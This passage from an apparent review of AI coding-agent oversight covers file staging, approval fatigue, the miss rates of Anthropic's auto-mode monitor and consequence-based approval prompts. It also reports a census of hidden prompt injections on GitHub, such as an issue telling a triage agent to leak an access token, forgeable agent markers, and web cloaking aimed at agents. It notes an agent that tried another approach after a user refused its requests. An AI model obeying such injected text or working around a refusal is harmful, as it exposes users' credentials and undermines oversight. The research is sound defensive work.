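These numbers don't measure how often agents damage files, because people mostly report striking cases and popular products attract more reports. The 83 weaknesses probably also inflate the harness's share, since a flaw in a filter is by definition a fault of the harness. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of the harm was permanent and another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair.

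### Staging, snapshots and dry runs

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the filesystem should enforce the limits, because every command that changes a file has to go through it. They built YoloFS, a layer with three functions that sits between the agent and the real files on a Linux computer.

Staging keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files. The agent sees its edits and deletions as if they had happened, but the originals stay unchanged until the user reviews the changes and commits them. The agent cannot commit them itself. Snapshots record the state after every command, and the agent receives a list of the files that the command changed. If a test program has deleted the source code, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try something else. Permission rules apply to locations rather than commands, so if the user has forbidden access to a folder of keys, the agent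 cannot open it with either a built-in tool or a Python script.

Version control, which programmers already use to restore old versions of files, can undo some of an agent's changes. But it tracks only selected files in a project, and an agent can delete the history along with the files.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted changes that looked like part of the task, such as a deployment script that copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original. The original files were still safe because YoloFS had only staged the changes.

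No people took part, so it is unknown whether a person would have rejected those three changes. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, whereas a real session may change hundreds of files, and a reviewer could easily miss the one that matters. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99 percent of the time with YoloFS and 98 percent without it, and interruptions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task with YoloFS. Codex, which uses a sandbox, also averaged 0.4. The test program allowed every request, so these figures measure how often a user would be interrupted, not how well the user would decide.

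YoloFS also covers only files. If an agent inside it tells a storage service to delete the `orders` backups, the service deletes them, and YoloFS has no local copy to restore. For such services, a dry run can at least predict what a command would do. Unlike staging, it gives only a prediction, which can be out of date by the time the real command runs.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) study this gap in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. A simple safeguard is to give each record a version number and refuse the action if the number has changed since the agent looked. But this also blocks actions after harmless changes. An audit note and a failed integrity check both raise the version number of a data snapshot, but only the failed check makes it unsafe to put the snapshot into use. A better safeguard checks, at the moment of the action, whether the conditions that make it safe still hold. For the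 backup tool, the service could check that a newer backup still exists and is intact, then delete exactly the two backups that the dry run listed.

### What software cannot undo

Services can make their own deletions reversible. Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to cancel the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately because existing scripts relied on immediate deletion. The PocketOS agent used the API, so it bypassed the 48-hour delay. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, however it is requested. PocketOS got its data back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

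Delaying permanent deletion for two days means that an agent told to free disk space frees none during that time. If the agent can also empty the store of deleted items, the delay protects nothing. The same is true of a backup that the agent can erase.

For actions outside the company's own systems, software can often only hold the action back or make amends afterwards:

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
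|---|---|---|
| Change a local file | Stage the change | Restore a snapshot |
| Delete data held by a service | Delay the deletion | Restore from a backup, if one survives |
| Charge a customer | Hold the request | Refund the money, though the customer may already have noticed or paid a fee |
| Send an email | Hold it in a queue | Send a correction |
| Read a secret key | Block access | Replace the key, though any data that someone took with it is gone |

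A leaked password is in some ways easier to deal with than leaked personal data, because the company can disable the password but cannot change a customer's medical history. Limits on what an agent can read therefore matter even when the agent has no permission to change anything.

Several research systems sort actions in roughly this way. *Cordon* (2026) rolls back local changes but treats messages, network requests and API calls as effects that software must delay, audit or compensate for. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups the steps of a task into a transaction, which either takes effect as a whole or is cancelled. It holds back whatever actions it can until the end, and releases irreversible ones only when the whole transaction is complete. If the task fails, it discards the held actions and tries to reverse those that have already happened, for example by cancelling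 a booking. This stops an agent from announcing a change to customers and then failing to make it, but does not help if the task finishes normally and the announcement is wrong.

Features that undo an agent's changes remain rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found them in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

These systems depend on identifying which actions are irreversible. Mohammadi and colleagues report that their system stopped irreversible actions from taking effect early when those actions were correctly classified. Classification is fairly easy for a tool called `send_email`, but much harder for a shell command or a tool that sends any web request, because the same tool can look up a price or place an order.

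## Can people judge the actions they are asked to approve?

People often approve actions they should refuse, including plainly dangerous ones, and they catch fewer of them as they see more approval prompts. They judge better when a prompt includes more facts about the action and the steps that led to it, but these prompts take longer to read. The largest study comes from a company that was about to replace most of its prompts with an automated check.

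### A dangerous command among routine ones

In that study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

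The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, in which a second model decides whether an action may go ahead, blocked it in 937 cases, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same throughout. The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more prompts. But fatigue within the session explains only part of the result, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have already had a habit of clicking through prompts, not understood the commands, or not cared what happened to a machine that wasn't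 theirs.

That last possibility is the study's main weakness. The testers were not working on their own code or real projects, so they had little to lose, and a developer with their own database at stake might well read more carefully. Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it published the results in August 2026 to explain why auto mode would become the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in the same test, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 percent. Even so, the gap is so large that auto mode would probably still do better than a typical user, though perhaps not than a careful one.

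In a blog post the next day, the software developer Simon Willison accepted the argument about fatigue. He pointed out that auto mode had still missed 11 percent of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of prompts for single actions, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) put the share at 93 percent. Attentive users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most of these commands probably are. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, so they evidently examine some of what it proposes. But rejecting a plan isn't always a safety decision, because a user may want a different design.

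Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

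### How a model approves actions

According to Anthropic's description from March, auto mode lets three kinds of actions go ahead without a check: actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file; edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control; and actions that match a narrow permission rule. The second model checks everything else.

That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could sway its decision, or the tools' output, which may contain hostile text. It mainly decides whether the user authorized the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

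The check has two stages. The first is a quick yes or no that leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about anything the first would block. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

Anthropic measured the check's errors on two sets of real actions. Among 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' sessions, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones, and the full check blocked 0.4 percent. The other set contained 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6 percent of these, and the full check missed 17 percent. The second stage therefore avoids many needless interruptions but misses more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 cases, the full check's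 true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

These cases came from real sessions, whereas the commands in the tester study were deliberately obvious. The 17 percent figure, though older, is therefore probably a better guide to everyday mistakes than the 11 percent figure. Yan also cites an outside benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the requests were deliberately ambiguous.

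In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode to people who had been running the agent with no checks. It wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviewed every action. The August study suggests that few people review that carefully, but the company still advises users to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. New terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, so users have to choose to do these checks.

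### Why asking more often can make oversight worse

It may seem safest to ask a person about every action. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that this can let more dangerous actions through, because each prompt uses up attention that a later one may need. Turan's model gives the chance r that a reviewer stops a dangerous action after ℓ prompts:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

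C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of prompts a person can answer before their attention slips. Up to that point, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further prompt lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent.

Suppose the capacity is 25, and an agent takes 100 actions of which only the last is dangerous. If the harness sends all of them for review, the reviewer is tired by the hundredth and has a 20 percent chance of stopping the dangerous action. If the harness sends only the 30 that look riskiest, including the dangerous one, the reviewer sees it as the thirtieth prompt and has a 90 percent chance of stopping it. Even if the harness misclassified the dangerous action as harmless one time in four and never sent it for review, the overall chance of stopping it would be 0.75 × 0.9, or about 68 percent.

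Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a language model and a few fixed rules had scored for risk. With a capacity of 25, the best policy required approval for 64 percent of the actions and let through 42 percent of the dangerous ones, compared with 57 percent when every action required approval. With a capacity of 50, the best policy required approval for 72 percent and let through 22 percent of the dangerous ones, compared with 39 percent when every action required approval.

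These results come from a simulation, not a study of people, and as Turan says, they follow directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. About two-thirds of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, far more than in ordinary work. One person decided which ones, and that judgement is open to dispute. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, it considered 45 safe as the "cautious" reviewer and 87 as the "pragmatic" one.

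Anthropic's testers got worse with more prompts, as in the model, but their rates of stopping dangerous actions were much lower. If the example above used their rates of 17 and 5 percent instead of 90 and 20, asking about 30 actions would stop the dangerous one about 13 percent of the time, and asking about all 100 would stop it 5 percent of the time. Fewer prompts would still be better, but the action would usually go ahead either way. Reducing the number of prompts therefore helps much less if people can't judge the actions they are still asked to approve.

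### How practitioners decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle these requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". Another described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away.

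In the small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and even that share is probably too high, because people tend to overstate their own diligence. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. That choice can be risky, since in the ordinary interface it gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool. The researchers built an alternative in which "Always Allow" covered only actions within a stated boundary. People chose it more often, but each approval gave the agent less access.

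In Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 76.6 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they did so for unexpected requests. Nearly all were more willing to allow actions that only read data, and about two-thirds were less willing to allow an action that did not fit the task.

This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if the prompt shows what kind of action the person is approving, and a command to run a script does not show that.

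Practitioners also consider whether they could undo an action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how. For the backup tool, the prompt could show whether the storage service keeps deleted backups for a while or erases them immediately.

A refusal can be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and tried another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Someone who clicks "deny" may object to one command or to the whole idea, and a single button doesn't show which. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users choose between the two. This would also help agents, which are more likely to stop when they receive an explicit prohibition than when an action fails.

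Approvals are also ambiguous. Turan proposes adjusting the rules for what to ask about based on what reviewers usually approve and reject, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline instead of a real preference. If Anthropic's testers are at all typical, a system that learned from reviewers' answers would learn to allow dangerous commands.

### Prompts that show consequences

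Most approval prompts give people little information for judging an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that plans and previews of changed text are the most informative things a tool can show. Tools generally reserve these for approvals of whole plans or file edits. The most common prompts are for single commands, and they usually show only the raw command on one line. This may be one reason Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than commands.

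Even a person who sees the full command may be unable to judge it if the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and later asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, the file has an ordinary name, and the request doesn't show where the report's contents came from.

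Hossain and colleagues built a prompt that does reveal this. A separate monitor records what the agent does, including which material went into each new file, and never relies on the agent's account. The prompt shows the user's original instruction, the exact action and one statement that connects them. In this case, the statement is that the attachment contains material from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The prompt links the statement to the recorded events so the reviewer can check it. It does not call the action a violation, and it leaves the decision to the reviewer.

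One study tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per kind. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instruction.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
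| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last two prompts contained the same facts, so the difference between them shows the effect of organizing those facts. After statistical adjustment, the consequence prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95 percent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so organizing the facts may have had no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each prompt.

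The volunteers may also have been more alert than people at work, where dangerous requests are much rarer than the one in two used in the study. The better prompts took 33 seconds each, so 100 decisions would take about 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short descriptions. A person could read a few such prompts a day carefully but would probably start skimming if they appeared for every command, so they make most sense when combined with a policy of asking less often.

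A consequence prompt also depends on the monitor detecting the consequence. In separate tests without human reviewers, the monitor detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions by itself, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52. The agent still completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. But when parts of the record were missing and the monitor blocked whatever it could not assess, the agent completed only 76.7 percent of legitimate tasks.

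If the monitor is wrong, its confident statement could mislead a reviewer more than the command alone would. Similarly, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that green ticks made people more confident in wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should give reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and measure how often they notice.

A shorter record of a command's effects may also help. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the approver receives a report of what the command changed. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw trace. A person could easily read a report of that size, which is roughly 150 words. But the approver in the tests was a language model, so the results do not show whether people would make better decisions with the report.

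### Are agents pushing people out of oversight?

Better prompts will help less if the people who read them gradually lose the skill to judge the actions described. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, believe this is happening and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare occasions when they have to step in. A developer who leaves the coding to an agent may become less familiar with the code, and so worse at reviewing it.

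Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train models partly on human feedback and use signs of user approval to evaluate agents. A tired person tends to approve whatever sounds fluent and confident. If a company counts those approvals as success, its training will favour proposals that are easy to skim, and people will examine the next ones even less. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure whether this happens, but they cite evidence that people already prefer chatbots that agree with them.

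Some of their remedies change the tools. For example, a reviewer could record an opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review a group of related actions together. Others change how work is organized. Staff could take regular breaks, rotate between tasks, and do some of the work without AI to stay in practice. An employer could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers notice them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results against staff.

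They also answer two objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong and that no interface prevents fatigue in someone who has been approving actions for hours.

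This position paper reports no experiment of its own. Some of its evidence on declining skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Approving an agent's actions could plausibly weaken people's skills too, but these studies do not establish that it does.

A different reply is that experienced users still oversee agents, but in a different way. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code interrupt the agent in about 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users do so in about 9 percent. A turn is the work an agent does between two messages from the user. Experienced users also approve everything automatically more often, in more than 40 percent of sessions by the time they reach 750 sessions, compared with roughly 20 percent for people with fewer than 50. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change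 of strategy, in which people stop checking each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

Salerno and colleagues' survey partly supports this. Of their respondents, 69.2 percent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 52.3 percent said they checked the result afterwards. But 40.2 percent said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

The rise in interruptions is also small in absolute terms. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on Anthropic's data, stresses that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. They still leave about 91 percent of turns uninterrupted. The data do not show how closely they watch those turns, or whether they interrupt the others to prevent harm or just to change the design.

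Independent data are less encouraging. In the real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to it. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported. Users more often corrected the agent after it had finished than interrupted it, even when they left all the coding to it, so they were not simply passive.

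However, correcting an agent afterwards doesn't help when an action can't be undone, and the interruption figures don't show how often people stop such actions in time.

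## Do people and their agents see the same information?

People and their agents mostly receive the same information, but an agent sometimes gets text that a person viewing the same page does not see. Two large 2026 studies found that most of this text is harmless and very little is hostile. A person could inspect nearly all of it, but usually only by opening the page's raw text or requesting the page in another format. This limits human legibility, which is how easily a person can see and understand what an agent read, did and changed.

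### One text for both readers

Coding agents that run in a terminal, such as Claude Code and Codex, give the most optimistic picture of legibility. The graphical editor Cursor runs its agent through a similar text channel. De Masi (2026), in *Terminal Is All You Need*, argues that competing companies settled on this design because it suits both people and agents. The agent's plans, commands and results appear in one stream of text, which gives the person an explanation and record of the work and a place to approve or refuse the next step.

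De Masi attributes this to three properties:

- *Representational compatibility.* Language models read and write text, and so do terminals, so the agent does not have to interpret a picture of a screen before it can act.
- *Transparency.* The agent's actions, reasoning and history appear where the person is already working, not in a separate log.
- *Low barriers to participation.* People can ask for what they want in ordinary language and no longer have to remember commands.

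An API also exchanges text, but De Masi points out that most people cannot follow it, so an interface that suits the agent may still be hard for its user to understand. Designers could give graphical programs the same three properties, for example by adding a lasting record of the agent's clicks and a plan the user can edit. Visual and spatial work will need graphical programs, because text alone cannot show it.

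The argument rests on older research about how people use computers and when they trust automation. De Masi proposes testing it with a study in which the same people would oversee an agent through a text stream and through a replay of a graphical screen. Researchers would measure how well people's trust matched the agent's reliability, how accurately they intervened and how the task turned out. Until someone runs that study, there is reason for caution because people in earlier experiments missed errors in detailed traces and approved dangerous commands in plain view. Being able to request a file search in English also does not help someone judge the shell command the agent then writes.

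The stream can also contain much less than the agent reads. In one of De Masi's examples, the terminal prints that the agent is reading `auth.py` and then that it has found a problem on line 42. The agent reads the code itself, but the person sees only these two lines. Few people would want to reread every file, but someone who sees only the terminal output would miss any text in the file that had been written for the agent.

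### How the two views separate

Many documents have a raw form and a displayed form. People write on GitHub in Markdown, a format that marks headings and links with plain symbols, and GitHub converts it into the page that readers see. Some of the raw text never appears on that page, such as HTML comments, which are notes between special markers that browsers do not display. People can also hide text by using invisible characters or by matching the text color to the background. Most agents receive the raw Markdown, including all of this hidden text.

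Websites can also send agents a separate version of a page. In February 2026, Cloudflare's *Markdown for Agents* introduced a feature that converts a page to Markdown when a program requests that format. The coding agents Claude Code and OpenCode already make such requests. The announcement takes 16,180 tokens in HTML and 3,150 in Markdown. The conversion should keep the words, but it usually loses the layout and pictures, so a person may learn something from a chart that the agent never receives.

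There are also small differences in wording. A saved Markdown copy of Cloudflare's documentation for this feature opens with a note directing the reader to an `llms.txt` index. A copy of the page Cloudflare shows to people, saved on a different day, has no such note. The difference is harmless, but someone reading that page would not know about it.

Time magazine has begun selling ads that only AI agents see. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reported in July 2026 that the publisher was placing the ads in the Markdown copies of its pages, and that Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute were among the first buyers. The ads are questions and answers about a brand, under a label that names the sponsor. Time and its advertisers hope that AI systems will repeat the information. Lane (2026) confirmed the practice in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents* by sending live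 requests to the site, and had not seen another publisher do this in production.

MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier* quotes Vincent Schmalbach saying that Time's human readers "have no idea it exists". They may not see the ad label either, since an agent could repeat a bank's claims in its answer without mentioning that they came from an ad.

The Economist has also tested versions of its marketing and sales material for agents, according to *The Economist is testing content read by AI agents* (Roush, 2026). But separate versions may not last. Search Engine Journal reported that Google's John Mueller called serving Markdown to bots "a stupid idea" and doubted that bots could follow the links. Rob Derow of the consultancy BCG X told Digiday that AI companies might come to treat ads for agents as cloaking and penalize the publishers. Cloaking means showing a search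 engine a different page from the one people see.

People can read other material but rarely do. Files such as `llms.txt` and `AGENTS.md` are usually public, but people have little reason to open them. They also have little reason to read compact tool output, which may omit details that a person would check, such as each backup's age in the earlier example.

### Hidden text on GitHub

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI. An issue is a bug report or request, and a pull request proposes a change to the code. Almost anyone with an account can write either on a public project, and the project's agents may then read it to sort reports or review changes.

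The researchers searched for hidden text instead of suspicious phrases, because 116 of the 123 texts found by a phrase search were false alarms. About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, mostly notes to human editors and markers left by ordinary tools. Language models picked out 13,141 of these items that seemed to address an AI. In 7,890 of them, GitHub had copied all the hidden text from the project's own form for new issues or pull requests. Reviewers checked the other 5,251 individually and confirmed 2,281, or about 16 per million items searched.

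| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims a task so that other agents leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A request that the AI reviewer comment in Japanese |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | 15% | A notice that agents must not fill in the part of a form meant for a person |
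| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | An attempt to make a project's agent reveal its credentials |

Even harmless hidden text can make oversight harder. About 11 percent of the texts that steered an agent's writing were plans that the author had deliberately hidden from human reviewers. The heading of one such plan, in the pandas-stubs project, described it as "invisible to human reviewers". An agent reviewing that change would have seen the plan, but a person would have missed it unless they opened the raw text.

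One of the attacks was an issue in Google's Gemini CLI project. The maintainers saw an ordinary bug report, but the raw text also contained instructions for the project's issue-sorting agent to expose an access token. Many attackers seem to have chosen their targets carefully. Twenty-four of the 43 attacks addressed a specific agent that the targeted project ran, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields.

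A single account posted 11 of the 43 attacks, using its own repositories as bait for other people's agents, so there were probably fewer attackers than attacks. Six other attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use, so some may have been unannounced tests.

On 10 November 2026, the hidden text of 34 attacks was still online. Maintainers had closed some of the issues that contained it, but closing an issue does not remove its text. Only one of the targeted projects had deleted the attack.

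The census gives a lower bound on the amount of prompt injection on GitHub. It excludes visible instructions, and in issues, pull requests and comments it counts only instructions hidden in HTML comments. Agents do much of their coordinating in comments, but the researchers had only a small sample of recent ones.

### Notes that agents leave for each other

Agents can conveniently coordinate through hidden comments, since they can all read the same thread. In one project, an agent tries to claim a task by posting a marker with an identifier, its name and the time. It then waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest marker takes the task.

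In new issues and pull requests, this use rose from 1.9 findings per million in June 2026 to 10.1 in September, and the number of projects doing it rose from 11 to 69. But five projects account for 56 percent of the coordination markers in the census, and the median project has one GitHub star, a measure of popularity. The two-thirds figure therefore mainly reflects a few small projects built around agents, and most software projects may never use such markers.

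These markers are only text, so anyone who can comment on a public issue can forge one by copying the format from an earlier comment. GitHub records who posted each comment, so a program can check the author and ignore strangers. If it checks only the marker, a stranger could claim tasks to keep the agents from doing them, or make it appear that someone had approved a change. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval, a change that is ready to merge or a skipped check.

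Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the programs that read these markers check who wrote them, so it is unknown how many of the ten projects are vulnerable. They also found no attack that copied a project's real marker. The closest was a false note on a Microsoft project claiming that an issue had already passed review, but the attacker had invented the note's format. For approvals, they recommend a visible label that only maintainers can set, which would let people see the approval too.

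### Whether the hidden attacks work

Nakibly and Babo also gave the 43 attacks to five models, each acting as the kind of agent the attack targeted. The models could request tool calls, but the researchers did not run the calls. Four models never followed the hidden instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed them wholly or partly in eight cases, or 19 percent. In seven of those cases, the attack targeted an agent that sorts new issues. Projects are likely to use a small, fast model for that job because the agent has to run on every issue.

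The results are only a rough guide to real projects, whose harnesses may have stronger or weaker defences. Each model also gave only one response per attack, so the test could not show what would happen over several steps. Resisting an attack sometimes meant failing the legitimate task too. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, and it still gave no answer for six of those after the researchers removed the hidden text.

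No model carried out an attack once the researchers had removed the HTML comments. This result was almost certain in advance, because all 43 attacks were in those comments. Such a filter is therefore a strong defence against hidden comments, but it does not block instructions that an attacker writes in visible text.

GitHub already uses such a filter. In November 2025, it published a rule that its hosted agents should receive only information that maintainers can clearly see. Its *Application card* describes a filter that removes hidden characters from issues and comments before its cloud agent reads them. This brings the agent's view closer to the person's, but removing all hidden text also removes the harmless notes that some projects depend on. The filter also does not protect other companies' agents that read the raw text.

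Nakibly and Babo would rather filter hidden text by author, removing what outsiders wrote and keeping what the project's own members wrote. This would stop most of the attacks they found. But people still would not see the text that members had hidden, so the filter would help security more than legibility.

### What websites send to agents

Websites can treat agents differently because an agent's requests usually include the name of its software. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, warned that a malicious site could use such clues to show people a harmless page and agents a hostile one. In a small test on a purpose-built site, one coding agent was run with three different models, and the attack worked with each. The test showed that the attack was possible, but not that anyone was using it.

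In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) looked for real differences between what websites show people and what they show AI agents. These are hard to detect because headlines and ads can change between any two visits. A simple text comparison flagged 7.2 percent of sites when both visits came from the same browser, and only slightly more when one came from a supposed AI agent.

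The researchers therefore visited each page many times within a minute or two. A single program, using the same network address throughout, identified itself as the Chrome browser on the first and last visits and on one visit at a random point in between. On the other visits it used the names of various AI agents, search engines and other programs. They measured how far an agent's copy differed from the browser's copies, beyond the page's normal variation:

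D = min(d(A, B₁), d(A, B₂)) − d(B₁, B₂)

A is the text that the site sent to the supposed agent, and B₁ and B₂ are the texts from the first and last Chrome visits. The distance d is 0 for texts with the same five-word sequences and 1 for texts with none in common. Suppose the two Chrome copies differ by 0.10. If the agent's copy differs from the closer one by 0.12, D is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, which is below the main test's threshold of 0.05. If it differs by 0.60, D is 0.50, which is far above the threshold. One added sentence would barely change D on a long page, so a second measure counts words that appear only in the agent's copy.

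The Chrome visit at a random point served as a control. The researchers set the thresholds so that the method would wrongly flag this visit on at most 1 percent of sites, and it did so on 0.9 percent. The method found 97 percent of the changes planted on test pages, but only 42 percent of the smallest deletions.

The researchers got usable results for 4,705 sites from the 10,000 most popular web domains in October 2026. When the program called itself ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's agent gives when it opens a page for someone, it received the same page as Chrome on 74 percent of sites, an altered page on 5 percent and a refusal on 21 percent. When the researchers revisited the flagged pages for all the AI names a few days later, 98.6 percent of the refusals and 90 percent of the alterations recurred.

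Sites refused 18 to 28 percent of requests under various AI names, compared with 0.5 percent for the Firefox browser and 5.7 percent for a made-up bot. They refused requests falsely identified as Google's search crawler about as often (22 percent), so many of these rules apply to well-known bots in general. Companies that deliver pages on a site's behalf do much of the refusing. Two of them, Cloudflare and Akamai, served 49 percent of the sites but accounted for 75 percent of the refusals.

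People could seldom have learned about these refusals from a site's published policy. In 88 percent of cases where a site refused an agent that fetches pages for users, its `robots.txt`, a public file of rules on which bots may visit, did not forbid that agent. The agent may not tell the user about the refusal either. When Chen and colleagues had six models answer questions from 38 refusal pages, nearly all the answers differed materially from those based on the page Chrome received. Those models had only the refusal page, whereas a real agent could look elsewhere or report that it had no access.

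Most of the alterations also had little to do with AI. Sites altered their pages 3.2 to 4.6 percent of the time for AI names, but also 2.9 percent of the time for the made-up bot. Typically, they sent a shorter or different version to any program that wasn't a browser.

Only four sites sent agents text addressed to AI that they did not send to browsers. Two sent documentation for coding agents, and one sent an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a news publisher, sent a bank's sponsored text in response to requests under every AI name, but not to browsers or Google's crawler. Chen and colleagues do not name the publisher, but they connect it with public reports about Time. None of the four resembled the attack that Zychlinski described.

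Websites more often try to influence agents openly. Of the 6,648 domains that returned a page, 17 percent had an `llms.txt` file. About 70 sites used theirs to tell models how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer or which of its products to recommend. In a test with six models, 56.9 percent of answers agreed with such an instruction when it was present, compared with 50.0 percent without it. The difference was almost the same when the researchers warned the models that the retrieved text was untrusted. Anyone can read these files, but someone who receives a recommendation from an agent has little reason to check them.

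### Would verified identity help?

The refusal rates apply to a program that claimed to be an agent but could not prove it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the network addresses their agents use so that sites can check such claims, but the researchers' requests came from other addresses. They therefore used Anthropic's own fetching tool to try to open 180 pages that sites had refused to give their program when it called itself Claude-User. The tool received 77 percent of the pages. It declined to open another 14 percent, for example because of the site's `robots.txt`, and sites blocked only 2 percent.

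Most of these sites had apparently refused the name because it was unproven, not because they block Anthropic's agent. The web is therefore probably more open to a large company's agent than the 21 percent figure suggests, although this check covered only one company.

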